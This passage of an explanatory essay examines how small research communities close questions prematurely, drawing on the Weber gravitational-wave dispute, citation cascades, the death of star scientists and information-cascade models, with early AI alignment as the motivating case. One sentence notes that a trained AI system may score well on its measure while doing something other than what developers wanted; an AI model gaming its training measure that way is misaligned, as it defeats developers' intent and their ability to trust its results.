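# How small research communities decide a question is closed, and what this has cost AI alignment

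## What does it mean for a research community to close a question?

A research community closes a question when its members stop arguing about the answer and build further work on it. AIDS researchers, for example, take it as given that HIV causes the disease and study treatment and prevention. Every field has to close many questions this way, because nobody could check everything their work relies on. But a community can also stop arguing before the evidence warrants it. In a small field, where the same people read, fund and review one another's work, there may be few outsiders to notice.

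AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers or users intend, especially when the systems are very capable, began as a field of that kind. The problem arises because developers train a modern AI system by adjusting it until it scores well on some measure, instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. A system may score well while doing something other than what they wanted. Alignment researchers work on ways of specifying aims, training systems towards them, inspecting the inside of trained systems and catching misbehaviour. The field took shape in the 2000s among a small group of writers and researchers, many of them around the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They held much of their discussion on blogs and the web forum LessWrong instead of in journals. The field now includes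 teams at the large AI companies, universities and government institutes. Its founders reasoned about machines far more capable than any that existed, and some of their conclusions, such as the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, became starting points for people who joined later.

### How controversies end

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from *Scientific Controversies*, a 1987 volume that Engelhardt and Caplan edited. It grew out of an American research programme that ran from 1978 to 1982 and involved more than thirty scholars. Its main case studies were public disputes over whether Laetrile worked against cancer, whether homosexuality was a disease, how safe a workplace had to be, and what nuclear power was good for.

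The philosopher of science Ernan McMullin held that a scientific controversy exists only while substantial parts of the community see merit on both sides of a public disagreement. Vallverdú (2005), in *¿Cómo finalizan las controversias?*, quotes him as saying that a controversy is a historical event, with a place and a date, and not just an abstract relation between evidence and hypothesis. So a controversy can end without any change in the evidence. McMullin named three ways it can end: resolution, closure and abandonment.

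Resolution, in which evidence and argument decide a question, is the ending most people associate with science. *Relative Frequency Controversies and the Growth of Biological Knowledge* (Kovaka and Novick, 2024) describes a case from biology. In the mid-twentieth century, biologists disputed whether one species could split into two without a barrier, such as a sea or mountain range, between the populations. Two papers in the 1960s showed how natural selection could cause such a split by favouring extreme traits over intermediate ones, and biologists conceded that it was possible.

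In McMullin's narrow sense, closure comes from something other than the evidence, such as politics, ethics or law. Vallverdú's history of saccharin gives an example. In 1907 the American toxicologist Harvey Wiley told President Theodore Roosevelt that saccharin was harmful. Roosevelt, whose doctor gave it to him every day, replied, "Anybody who says saccharin is injurious to health is an idiot." Saccharin went on sale over Wiley's objections, and scientists argued about its safety, on and off, until 2000.

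A question is abandoned when the people working on it drop it or die, and nobody takes it up again. Biologists argued for decades over how often extravagant sexual displays evolve because they advertise good genes, and how often because mates happen to like them. Kovaka and Novick point out that disputes of this sort rarely end in an answer; instead, the participants lose interest.

The philosopher Tom Beauchamp sorted the endings more finely. In *Ethical theory and the problem of closure* (1987), a chapter of the same volume, Beauchamp observed that the word "closure" blurs the difference between an ending that reaches the truth and one that stops short of it. Vallverdú lists Beauchamp's five senses of the word:

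- Sound argument closure. One side has an argument that settles the matter, as when Andrew Wiles's proof ended the question whether Fermat's last theorem is true.
- Consensus closure. The parties agree that the results are good enough to stop, without a decisive argument. By 1963 most biologists agreed that geographical separation was the only way of forming new species that mattered, although nobody had shown the alternative to be impossible.
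- Procedural closure. The parties follow steps that someone laid down in advance for ending the dispute. The US National Institutes of Health held consensus conferences for this purpose. Markle and Chubin (1987), in *Consensus Development in Biomedicine*, studied the one on liver transplants and concluded that it contained the controversy without resolving it.
- Natural death closure. Interest moves elsewhere, as in McMullin's abandonment. Some biologists now urge their colleagues to give up sorting each new species by whether a barrier produced it.
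- Negotiation closure. The parties strike a bargain that suits them. A report on atomic radiation from 1956, which Miller (2013), in *When is consensus knowledge based?*, retells from the work of the historian John Beatty, comes close. Leading American geneticists put their names to a common statement that hid major disagreements among them about safe doses, partly because they feared that physicists would otherwise claim the subject.

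Vallverdú adds a variant, closure by imitation, that matters a lot for small fields. When the US Food and Drug Administration banned the sweetener cyclamate in 1969, the authorities in Sweden and Finland prepared to follow within days, without running their own tests. This is deference, adopting a view because trusted people hold it. Deference is often sensible, but three agencies that share an opinion may be relying on only one set of experiments.

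These categories suit public disputes, where courts and regulators can force an ending. A small research field has few such bodies, so most of its questions probably close by consensus, imitation or natural death. Those endings are also the least likely to leave a record of which argument won.

This report uses "closure" more broadly than McMullin does, to mean the state in which a community stops treating a question as open, whatever the reason. "Resolution" keeps roughly McMullin's meaning, which is closure brought about by evidence and argument on the question itself. The broad sense is practical because an observer can establish that a community treats a question as finished before deciding who was right. A dispute about vitamin C illustrates this. The chemist Linus Pauling and the surgeon Ewan Cameron claimed that doses of ten grams or more a day could control or ease cancer. The Mayo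 Clinic ran two randomised trials, in 1979 and 1985, and both came out negative. Martin and Richards (1995), in a survey of how scholars analyse controversies, give more than one account of what happened. In one, the trials refuted Pauling. In another, the Mayo researchers ignored the theory behind the treatment when they designed the trials, and the cancer establishment then ended the dispute by denying Pauling a professional platform and blocking further tests. The episode counts as resolution in the first account and as McMullin's closure in the second, but both agree that mainstream cancer researchers treated the question as finished.

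### Whether the answer is true, and whether anyone is still looking

When a community closes a question, people easily confuse whether the answer is true, whether the community was justified in accepting it given what its members knew at the time, and whether they stopped looking. The first two give four combinations, since a community can accept either a true or a false answer with or without justification.

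| | The answer was right | The answer was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The community was justified | HIV causes AIDS. | Newton's laws hold exactly at every speed, as physicists believed before relativity. |
| The community was not justified | Matter consists of tiny particles, as the school of Epicurus taught in antiquity with no means of testing it. | Passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, in an imagined field where tobacco companies pay for every study. |

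Premature closure covers the whole bottom row. A community closes a question prematurely when the available evidence and arguments don't yet justify closing it, even if the answer later proves right. Miller compares the Epicureans to a person who reads the correct time off a broken watch. They were lucky, because the same method would usually have given a wrong answer.

The tobacco case is also Miller's, from *The Social Epistemology of Consensus and Dissent*. Miller supposes that the studies seem robust and are of several kinds, covering human populations, living organisms and cells in the laboratory. A researcher inside that field would feel entirely justified. Miller calls this epistemic misfortune, a condition in which something systematically misleads people and they have little or no chance of finding out on their own.

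"Right" and "wrong" are rather crude categories. Newton's mechanics is strictly false, yet, as Miller notes in *The Social Dimensions of Scientific Knowledge* (2024), physicists still teach and use it because it is a good enough approximation for most purposes. An assumption in any field may turn out to be sound within limits that nobody had thought to state.

The answer to the third question, whether anyone is still looking, can be yes or no in any of the four cells. For example, physicists still test general relativity even though they accept it, and the biologists who lost interest in sexual displays stopped looking without having found an answer.

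Time often shows whether an answer was right, but it is harder to establish whether the community was justified in accepting it, particularly for an outsider who cannot follow the technical argument. Miller proposes that an outsider may infer knowledge from agreement only when knowledge best explains the agreement, and gives three conditions. The researchers must share standards of evidence and mean the same things by their terms. Several different kinds of evidence must seem to support the conclusion. The people who agree must also be socially diverse, so that a common interest or bias does not explain their agreement equally well.

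Philosophers dispute the last condition. Miller reports an objection from Jacob Stegenga, who thinks that more rigorous methods of assessing evidence can serve the same purpose and that too much diversity interferes with them. Aviezer Tucker thinks the size of the group matters as well as its diversity, because a small mixed group may well agree by accident, while a large one probably will not. Miller doubts that even size and diversity together are enough. The leaders of the world's orthodox religions, Miller points out, disagree about basic doctrine yet all reject homosexuality, and their agreement is no evidence that they are right. On all of these views, agreement within a small group of like-minded people is weak evidence by itself, so an outsider has to examine the group's arguments, which may be excellent.

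### Why fields need closed questions

The best-known case for closure comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962). Kuhn argued that most research is "normal science", which rests on agreement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Change*, researchers share a set of concepts, a view of which problems are worth posing, and solved problems that serve as models for new ones. A physicist can therefore calculate an orbit without first defending the notion of force, and researchers can spend whole careers on details that nobody would reach if every paper began by rearguing the foundations.

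Shared assumptions also help researchers find mistakes. Someone who knows precisely what a theory predicts will notice when a measurement doesn't match. Kuhn called these failures anomalies. Researchers set many of them aside, which is reasonable because every theory has some. A few are so severe and persistent that researchers start to doubt the foundations, but even then they keep the old theory until they have another to replace it.

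Schindler argues in *Normal Science* that early critics were wrong to read Kuhn as describing, or even recommending, dogmatism, because normal scientists have good grounds for their commitment and handle anomalies pragmatically. Other writers think Kuhn made ordinary research sound too placid. Martin Rudwick, a paleontologist turned historian, writes in *Constructive Controversy and the Growth of Knowledge* that normal science was often more innovative than Kuhn's model allowed. Dascal goes further in *Epistemology, Controversies, and Pragmatics* and calls controversy the "natural state" of science, arguing that serious criticism needs a live opponent whose replies nobody can fully predict.

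Kuhn and Dascal disagree less than they seem to, since a field can argue fiercely about some things while leaving others alone. The more important question is whether work that builds on a closed assumption would expose a fault in it. Astronomers with a badly mistaken law of gravity will soon find that planets are not where the law predicts. Alignment's early researchers had no comparable check, because the machines they reasoned about did not exist. Later work could build on a mistaken premise without producing any anomalies, so the strongest part of Kuhn's defence applied only weakly to their field.

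### How to tell that a question is closed

When a research community has closed a question, authors state the answer without arguing for it, teachers present it as a premise to reason from, and colleagues take doubt as a sign that the doubter has not done the reading. All three signs appear in Miller's account of HIV and AIDS. Universities teach as fact that HIV causes AIDS, research and treatment rest on that claim, and most scientists dismiss the few dissenters' objections as groundless.

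The wording can also show roughly when a question closed. In 1963 the biologist Ernst Mayr opened a chapter by saying that the dominance of geographical speciation "is now quite generally accepted". People write such sentences when a question has only recently closed, and later they stop mentioning that it was ever in doubt.

Unanimity is too strict a test. Tucker would require it, at least among experts, but Miller replies that any large enough community will contain some dissenters, and that the test should be whether the majority view has become part of the field's institutions while dissent has become marginal. Researchers have tried to measure consensus. The historian Naomi Oreskes classified the abstracts of papers on global climate change and found none that took the sceptics' position. Uri Shwed and Peter Bearman wrote an algorithm that detects clusters in citation networks, on the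 assumption that authors mostly cite work they agree with. Their critics answered that the clusters change when approving citations are separated from hostile ones, which requires reading the papers.

Private belief is a poorer guide than any of these signs. Miller uses "accepting" a claim to mean taking it for granted in one's reasoning, which people can do without believing it. Some eighteenth-century scientists thought that heat was a fluid called caloric, and others regarded caloric as a useful fiction, but both groups reasoned with it. A question can therefore stay closed even when many people in the field privately doubt the answer. The geneticists of 1956 went further and told the public that a question was closed while they were still arguing among themselves. Often only the few researchers who took part directly in a dispute, whom the sociologist Harry Collins called the core set,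 can know how much doubt remained when it ended.

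## How does a dispute end, and what keeps it closed?

Collins developed the idea of the core set while following a dispute over gravitational waves, the ripples in space and time that Einstein's general theory of relativity predicts. Joseph Weber, a physicist at the University of Maryland, announced in 1969 that he had detected them. By about 1975 almost no other physicist believed him. Collins first interviewed the scientists in 1972, as a graduate student, doing eight interviews that year and fourteen more in 1975 and 1976 (Collins 2016, *The book, the author, the community and expertise*). The case has become a standard example of how scientists close a question, partly because scholars still disagree about whether evidence or persuasion closed it.

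### The experimenter's regress

Suppose one physicist reports a new effect, and a second repeats the experiment and sees nothing. Either the effect does not exist or the second physicist botched the experiment. Reading the write-up may not settle which, because experimenting is a craft, and skilled people know a good deal that they never write down. Scientists therefore often judge an experiment by its result. If a student finds that water boils at 80 degrees at sea level, the teacher knows that the student has gone wrong somewhere. But that check fails when the result itself is in dispute. For gravitational waves, the reasoning runs in a circle:

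1. To find out whether detectable waves reach the Earth, physicists must build a good detector and look.
2. A good detector is one that gives the right result.
3. The right result is a signal if detectable waves reach the Earth, and no signal if they don't.
4. Nobody knows which of these is right until someone has looked with a good detector, which leads back to the first step.

Collins described this problem in *The Seven Sexes* (1975) and later named it the experimenter's regress. It did not arise for physicists copying a laser, because a laser either produces a beam or doesn't, so those whose copy failed knew they had built it badly. Collins also covers laser building in *Changing Order* (1985), and Feiten's *Detecting Gravitational Radiation* lists it as that book's example of science in its normal phase.

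Collins claims less than some critics supposed. In his early work he thought he was showing that the physical world is a social construct. Collins (2018) writes in *Gravitational waves and scientific realism* that by 1981 he had concluded that nobody could prove this. He kept the narrower claim that data do not settle a dispute in the short term while some scientists are willing to argue against a given interpretation of them.

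### What Weber reported, and who tried to repeat it

Weber's detectors were large aluminium bars. A passing gravitational wave should make such a bar vibrate very slightly, but heat and local disturbances also make it vibrate. Weber therefore used two bars, about 1,000 kilometres apart (Koberlein 2015, *Joseph Weber and the Failed Search for Gravitational Waves*), and looked for moments when both vibrated at once. To estimate how many of these coincidences were accidental, he shifted one record in time against the other and counted again. If there were more coincidences without the shift than with it, that would suggest a common cause outside both laboratories.

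Weber found such an excess. He also found that the events followed a 24-hour cycle that seemed to match the bars' orientation towards the centre of the galaxy. Franklin (2010), in *Gravity Waves and Neutrinos*, notes that this pattern gave the claim some early credibility, although it should have counted against it. The Earth does not absorb gravitational waves, so a bar should respond equally well when the source is beneath it, and the cycle should have lasted twelve hours. The pattern later disappeared. A bigger difficulty was that Weber was detecting events about a thousand times as often as calculations from Einstein's theory allowed.

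Physicists took Weber's claim seriously enough to spend years checking it. Time's *Fractions* reported failed attempts to confirm it in half a dozen countries. In October 1973, Physics Today's *No gravity‐wave confirmation by the new experiments* described two of them. Richard Garwin and James Levine at IBM had run a bar detector for 18 days, and Anthony Tyson at Bell Laboratories had run one for three months. Neither group detected signals as strong as those Weber had reported.

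These results alone did not settle the matter. The abstract of the IBM paper, Levine (1973), gave two possible interpretations: Weber's events of 1969 and 1970 were not gravitational waves, or waves of that number and strength were no longer arriving in 1973. Weber also suggested that his bars might hold stored energy that a wave could release, which would make them more sensitive than anyone had calculated. Ronald Drever's group tested this idea on their own bar. For two months they fed it pulses too weak to register, and none became detectable.

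Weber and his critics also disagreed about how to analyse the data. The critics preferred a linear procedure, and Weber a nonlinear one. Under Weber's procedure, a single large pulse could cross the detection threshold several times while the bar kept ringing, and so produce several coincidences where the linear procedure counted one. He admitted that the linear procedure was better at finding the short pulses most physicists expected, and inferred that the real pulses must be longer. Levine replied that repeated crossings would increase the noise as much as the signal.

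Even the instruments' designs left room for argument. Kafka and Schnupp, who published a final negative result in 1978, said that they had kept their experiment as similar to Weber's as possible and that all the others had departed from his in some way. Weber could therefore object that hardly anyone had truly repeated his work. A similar objection was made to the Mayo Clinic's vitamin C trials.

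### Garwin's intervention

In *Son of Seven Sexes*, Collins (1981) argues that the early negative results were ambiguous. An experimenter who saw nothing could conclude either that there were no waves or that he lacked the skill to find them. In Collins's account, the dispute ended when scientists, first Garwin and then others, began to say plainly in print that such results counted against Weber's claims. Collins later wrote that certain scientists had "killed" those claims by working to get everyone to agree on which experiments were competent.

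Garwin had evidence besides his own null result. David Douglass of the University of Rochester, who had set up a bar detector to work with Weber, discovered a programming error in Weber's analysis that created false coincidences. He described it in a letter to Weber on 14 September 1973. Douglass told Inside Science that Weber at one time meant to retract but never did, and that Garwin went public because of this.

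In June 1974 Garwin was due to speak at a meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with Weber and Douglass in the front row. He said he did not want to embarrass them, and offered to sit down if either would stand up and admit the error. Neither did, so he gave the talk. That December he wrote to Physics Today that the Maryland group had published "no credible evidence at all" for its claim. Weber answered that his knowledge rested on other data. In his next letter to the magazine, headed *More on gravity waves*, Garwin complained that this did not address the charge.

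### Was the evidence enough?

The physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin thinks physicists had enough evidence to reject Weber's claim. Six other experiments had failed to find the waves. The groups that ran them had exchanged data and programs and confirmed one another's results. They had also run Weber's own nonlinear procedure on their data and still found nothing, a result Weber never explained.

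Franklin puts particular weight on calibration. The critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and detected them. Weber could not detect such pulses, and neither could the critics when they used his procedure. Besides making the programming error, Weber had reported coincidences between two detectors whose data came from times four hours apart, so no single wave could have caused them, and his method would find a signal in almost any data.

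The dispute between Collins and Franklin was a well-known part of the "Science Wars" of the 1990s, in which sociologists and philosophers fought over whether science is objective. *Relativistic Lighthouses* (2014) summarises it as a disagreement over whether physicists had rational grounds for closing debates. The main point of contention was calibration. Perovic (2017), in *Experimenter's regress argument, empiricism, and the calibration of the Large Hadron Collider*, explains that Franklin sees calibration as a way to check an instrument independently of how anyone interprets the disputed result, which would break the circle. Collins holds that calibration can't do this alone, because scientists must first agree that the artificial test pulse is a fair substitute for a real signal. In notes on his publications hosted by Cardiff University, he argues that Weber could have held out longer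 by refusing to accept the test pulses.

Weber could have refused, but he would then have had to explain why a bar that missed a known pulse of energy could catch an unknown one, and why his critics' bars did the reverse. Scientists can nearly always defend a claim by adding assumptions, and at some point their colleagues may reasonably stop listening. Franklin's case that physicists had reached that point by 1975 seems convincing, but it doesn't explain the timing. Douglass found the error in 1973, and the two American null results appeared the same year, but nobody drew the blunt conclusion in public until Garwin did. "Resolution" is therefore a fair name for the ending, although somebody had to state publicly what the evidence already supported.

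Later work supports the physicists' verdict. Collins counts about half a dozen further claims before 2015, from detectors more sensitive than Weber's, and physicists rejected all of them. The September 2015 detection, which they accepted, came from an instrument with four-kilometre arms that could register changes of a ten-thousandth of the width of a proton.

The Weber dispute ended with one side beaten, but a core set can also converge on an answer that neither side had foreseen. Rudwick reconstructed an argument among British geologists of the 1830s in which about a dozen leading figures reached such an answer after some eight years, and geologists still accept it.

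### After the verdict

Once a community has agreed on the right result, its members can use it to judge new experiments. They then no longer face the regress, and an experimenter who reports a conflicting result looks incompetent. Collins makes this point about the 2015 detection, which gave physicists a new basis for assessing later work. Physicists had judged Weber in the same way after 1975.

Critics had accused Weber of adjusting his detection threshold until a signal appeared, and Garwin and Levine had shown by computer simulation that this could produce a signal from noise. In 1976 Weber and his collaborators published a detailed defence, in which they presented the data at a series of thresholds and reported that the excess persisted, usually at three standard deviations or more. In a letter to *Nature* the next year, Weber added that he had stopped processing the data in 1972 to avoid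 bias.

Franklin found that the two papers received seven citations between 1977 and 1981, none very positive, and that no author discussed the new evidence about thresholds. Weber's 1970 paper had received 149 citations, but the 1976 defence received 14, three of them from Weber himself. Franklin suspects the only way to check the claim would have been to let another physicist reanalyse Weber's data.

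Physicists probably lost nothing by ignoring the defence, given everything else they knew. But a reader outside the field could not have told that from their silence, because a community that has stopped listening ignores good and bad defences alike. Yet outsiders can be more certain than insiders, Collins observes in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* (2015), because scientific work looks more decisively right or wrong the further one stands from it. A few years after a hedged abstract appeared in 1973, it had become common knowledge that Weber was refuted.

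Physicists closed Weber's claim but kept searching for gravitational waves. They cited the failure to confirm his results as a reason to build more sensitive detectors. Tyson told Lindley, in *A Fleeting Detection of Gravitational Waves*, that the failure had only made researchers try harder. Continuing the search made it relatively safe to close the claim, because the better detectors would have picked up any waves as strong as Weber's. A community that also stops working on the subject loses this chance to find out that it was wrong.

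### Raising the price of doubt

The French sociologist Bruno Latour offered a more general account of why people stop objecting. In *Science in Action* (1987), he follows an imaginary reader who doubts a claim in a scientific paper. The paper cites others in its support, so the reader must dispute those too, then the data behind them and the instruments that produced the data. A reader who still isn't satisfied needs a rival laboratory, with the money, staff and allies to run it. Most doubters give up long before that. Latour used the term "black box" for a claim that people use without examining what supports it.

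A claim may be hard to challenge simply because a great deal of good work supports it, and this difficulty can protect a field from idle objections. But an error can also become hard to challenge once enough people have built on it. In a field with few experiments, the difficulty is different, because a doubter must read a long chain of arguments and risk looking ignorant to the people who wrote them.

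Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker used the history of the bicycle to describe two easier ways to close a dispute in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts* (1984). Early bicycles with a high front wheel tended to throw their riders over the handlebars. The makers of one model, the Facile, advertised it as almost absolutely safe. Pinch and Bijker called one of these ways rhetorical closure, in which a dispute ends when the relevant people see the problem as solved, whether or not anything has changed.

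Their other mechanism is to redefine the problem. Inventors first offered the air-filled tyre as a cure for vibration. Racing cyclists did not mind vibration and laughed at the tyre until riders who used it began winning races. People then accepted it as a way to go faster, and the argument over its merits ended for reasons that had little to do with vibration. Collins remarks that much depends on what people want, since a dangerous high-wheeler is better than a safe bicycle for showing off.

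Researchers close questions in both ways. Someone writing a review article can declare a problem solved, and readers who trust the review will treat it as solved. One neurologist traced in detail how far such a claim can spread.

### How citations can turn a conjecture into a fact

Inclusion body myositis is a muscle disease of unknown cause. Many specialists came to believe that β amyloid, a protein better known from Alzheimer's disease, builds up in patients' muscle fibres and damages them. In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) collected all 242 English-language papers in PubMed that made statements about this claim and mapped the 675 citations they gave in support.

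Only ten of the papers most important to the argument contained primary data on whether the claim was true. Four supported it, all from one laboratory, and two of those probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. The other six weakened or contradicted the claim. In three of these, independent laboratories examined 35 patients in total and found no affected fibres in 28 and at most five in each of the rest, although a typical biopsy section contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94 per cent of the 214 citations to these ten papers.

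Rivalry between laboratories does not easily explain the imbalance. Two of the neglected papers came from the group that wrote the four famous ones, and that group largely ignored its own unwelcome results.

Greenberg identified several ways in which the belief grew:

- Authors cited review articles and laboratory models as support, although these contained no data on whether patients had the protein in their muscles. Four reviews by one research group lay on 95 per cent of all the chains of citation in the network.
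- Some authors cited a paper for something it did not show. One study had found none of the protein in three of five patients and only a few affected fibres in the other two. Three later papers cited it as confirmation.
- A hypothesis hardened into a fact. One paper proposed that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later one cited it for the flat statement that the deposits come first.

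The same citation habits appeared in grant proposals. Greenberg requested 27 proposals from the US National Institutes of Health under freedom-of-information law and received nine, apparently the most relevant. Eight contained biased or inaccurate citations, which applicants sometimes used to justify the research they proposed.

Greenberg suggests that the belief may have been an information cascade, in which people rationally copy earlier choices and so stop sharing their own evidence. Citation patterns alone can't establish this, because they don't show what each author privately knew. Some authors may never have come across the critical papers, which no review article mentioned.

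The study has other limits. Greenberg examined one belief and did not test whether it was true. Classifying citations as supportive or critical takes judgement, and a second investigator checked only 17 per cent of the papers, though that included every paper with primary data. The most dramatic figure, a 777-fold rise in supportive chains of citation between 1996 and 2007, exaggerates the growth in support, because one new citation to a well-connected review adds many chains at once. The number of supportive citations rose sevenfold. The imbalance among the ten data papers is the stronger evidence, and readers can interpret it without network theory.

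### When a leading scientist dies

Citation habits affect which evidence people see, and a dominant figure may also affect who joins a field. The physicist Max Planck remarked that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents die and a new generation grows up with it. Earlier researchers had looked for evidence that older scientists are slower to accept revolutionary ideas, and found little. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a related idea on ordinary biomedical research.

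The economists identified 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active, at a median age of 61. They used an algorithm to group the literature around these scientists' recent papers into 3,076 narrow subfields. The algorithm compares articles by subject matter and ignores who cites or works with whom. The economists then matched these subfields with 31,142 subfields of similar scientists who had not died, and compared how publication changed in the two groups after each death.

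Articles by the dead scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent relative to the comparison group. Articles by people who had never worked with the scientist rose by 8.6 per cent, and within five years this rise had made up for the fall. Most of the newcomers came from outside the subfield. They worked on its mainstream topics but drew on more recent ideas and on literature the subfield had not been using. The number of articles by non-collaborators that reached the top one per cent by citations rose by about 38 per cent.

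The stars had apparently not been blocking anyone directly, since only three of the 452 sat on federal grant review panels in the five years before they died, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge such a prominent scientist. The increase was larger where the star had been more highly cited. It also looked smaller in subfields where researchers shared a narrow set of ideas or mostly wrote papers with one another, and where the star's collaborators held positions of influence. These last comparisons are correlations, and many of the differences are not statistically significant.

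The study is indirect evidence about closed questions because it measures who publishes and what they cite, and the newcomers did not generally overturn what the subfield believed. They also did not publish more in total. They moved effort from other subjects, so science as a whole may not have gained. The economists could identify authors only if they were on US medical faculties or had federal health grants, and they warn against applying the results to fields organised differently. They also note that gatekeeping may do some good in a young field, for much the same reasons Kuhn gave in defence of normal science.

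### Do close-knit communities get things wrong more often?

Citation habits and deference to a star would matter little if close-knit groups reached reliable answers anyway. *Centralized scientific communities are less likely to generate replicable results* (Danchev, Rzhetsky and Evans, 2019) tested claims from a database of published statements that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene in human tissue. It compared them with results that no research community had filtered, from a programme in which robots had measured the effects of thousands of compounds on genes in a range of cells. The two sources had 51,292 claims in common.

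A claim counted as replicated if the robots' data showed an effect in the same direction. Chance alone would produce a match about half the time, and the actual rate was 55.6 per cent. The rate was 60.4 per cent among effects that held up across different cells, doses and durations.

To study communities, the researchers had to leave out the 89 per cent of claims that had appeared in only one paper. Of the rest, they kept the 2,493 that had support from more than one paper and a consistent effect in the robots' data. For each claim, they measured how far the papers shared authors, methods and references, and how far a few people dominated the authorship, which they called centralisation. The odds of replication for claims from the most centralised communities were 0.36 times those for claims from the least centralised (95 per cent confidence interval 0.27 to 0.48). A claim widely supported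 only within a centralised community was about as likely to replicate as a claim from a single paper.

The study also found that two papers on the same claim agreed 98.9 per cent of the time when they shared an author, against 88.9 per cent when they came from separate teams. Some of that extra agreement may reflect skill or identical conditions, but the replication results suggest that some of it is weak evidence that the papers are right.

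Danchev and colleagues can't show that centralisation causes unreliable results. Independent laboratories may prefer to follow up effects that already look robust, in which case a claim's reliability would explain why its community is decentralised. The outcome is also coarse, since it measures only whether the direction of an effect matched, not its size, and the robots' measurements contain errors. Still, the association is strong, and it persisted when the researchers allowed for how much each effect varied between experimental conditions.

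### What this implies for small fields

Physicists could close the Weber dispute on good grounds because several groups had built detectors and could test them with pulses of known strength. A small field may have only one group able to check a claim, and no equivalent of those pulses to test its methods with. The experimenter's regress is then harder to escape, and someone as outspoken as Garwin could end a dispute just as quickly without evidence like his.

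Greenberg's case matters because small fields tend to have few introductions and surveys. If one group writes most of them, a newcomer can read them all and still see only the evidence that group selected. But a small literature has the advantage that one person can read all of it. The dispute over β amyloid depended on ten papers, which a sceptical specialist could have read in a few days.

Azoulay and colleagues' study of dead scientists gives less definite guidance. The founders of a young field are usually still at work and have often trained or funded many of the others in it, so outsiders may hesitate for the reasons the study describes. But Azoulay and colleagues also think that fields in which people work alone or in very small groups may change more easily, and early AI alignment was more like those fields than like a biomedical laboratory. The founders' shared assumptions may also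 have helped the field get started.

Danchev's results suggest that when the same dozen people write, review and discuss most of the work in a field, ten papers that agree may be little stronger evidence than one. Such a field can't quickly recruit a second, independent community, but its members can vary their methods. When tested separately, diversity of methods predicted replication about as well as separate authorship did, with odds ratios of 6.30 and 6.31. But the two tend to occur together, and in a model that included all the measures, centralisation and the amount of published support accounted for most of the effect of both. A small group that tries several methods may therefore gain less than those odds ratios suggest if the same few people choose the methods and interpret the results.

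## Why would reasonable researchers agree too early?

A community can settle on a wrong answer even if none of its members are careless, biased or dishonest. Since the early 1990s, economists and philosophers have built mathematical models of groups whose members all reason sensibly from what they know but still agree on the wrong answer, sometimes permanently. The models leave out most of what happens in real research, so they are useful mainly for working out which features of a group make early agreement more likely.

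### Copying people who know no more than you do

In 1992 the economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published a model of how fads and customs spread. Applied to research, the model describes researchers who decide, one after another, whether a new approach is worth pursuing. Each has some private evidence, perhaps a pilot study, that points to the right answer two times in three. Each also sees what all the earlier researchers decided, but not the evidence behind those decisions. They all want to be right, and anyone who finds the evidence evenly balanced flips a coin.

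Suppose the approach really is worth pursuing. The first researcher has only the private evidence and follows it. If the second researcher's evidence agrees with the first decision, the second makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two pieces of evidence cancel out and the second flips a coin. That gives six possibilities for the first two researchers:

| First researcher's evidence | Second researcher's evidence | Second researcher's choice | Probability | Outcome |
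|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | 4/9 | Both right |
| Right | Wrong | Right, by coin flip | 1/9 | Both right |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong, by coin flip | 1/9 | They disagree |
| Wrong | Right | Right, by coin flip | 1/9 | They disagree |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong, by coin flip | 1/9 | Both wrong |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | 1/9 | Both wrong |

If the first two researchers agree, the third should join them, even with private evidence that points the other way. That evidence cancels out the first decision, but the second is still some evidence for the shared view, because the second researcher may have relied on private evidence rather than a coin toss. The fourth researcher knows that the third would have joined regardless, and so learns nothing from the third decision. The fourth therefore faces the same choice as the third and should also join, as should everyone after that. This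 is an information cascade, and from the third researcher on, nobody's private evidence reaches anyone else.

If the first two disagree, their decisions cancel out and the third researcher starts afresh. So each pair begins a correct cascade with probability 5/9, begins a wrong one with probability 2/9, and leaves the matter open with probability 2/9. Call the probability of eventually ending in a wrong cascade *w*. Either the first pair starts one, or the first pair disagrees and the next pair faces the same odds:

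*w* = 2/9 + (2/9)*w*, which gives *w* = 2/7.

A cascade starts quickly, since the chance that ten researchers decide without one is less than one in a thousand. If 101 researchers decide one after another, the group will be right about 71 per cent of the time, hardly better than the 67 per cent that any one of them would manage alone. If all 101 had instead shared their private evidence and gone with the majority, they would have been right more than 99.9 per cent of the time.

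A rational member of a cascade would not be very confident that the crowd is right. Someone whose own evidence contradicts the crowd should put the chance at only 5/9, however many people have joined. If somebody publishes a single contrary result, no stronger than one researcher's private evidence, the next person with contrary evidence will act on their own evidence, and decisions will again reveal what individual researchers have found.

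Real people may be harder to shift from an early consensus than the model predicts. The philosopher Kevin Zollman reviews laboratory experiments in *Beliefs and Social Networks* in which volunteers privately receive a clue and then announce their guesses in turn. The groups wasted information much as the model predicts. Some individuals stuck to their own clue when they should have copied others, which helped everyone after them. But participants failed to realise that later announcements in a cascade add almost no information, and in one experiment even a clue strong enough to break a cascade did not always break it.

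Zollman also notes that a wrong cascade can last forever only if there is a limit to how strong any one researcher's private evidence can be. If there is some chance that a researcher will find evidence strong enough to outweigh any number of predecessors, a large enough group will eventually get the answer right.

The cascade model fits best where researchers see only one another's decisions, as they often do when they choose a topic, decide whom to hire, or cite a claim they have not checked. Greenberg suspected a cascade in the β amyloid literature for that reason. The model fits papers less well because researchers normally publish their evidence along with their verdicts, but that may not be enough to prevent a cascade.

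### When researchers share their results

It solves only part of the problem, according to the model in Zollman's *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). Zollman borrowed the model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, and introduces it with four medical researchers who put the probability that a new treatment is better than the old one at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on whichever treatment they think is better, so only the last two test the new one.

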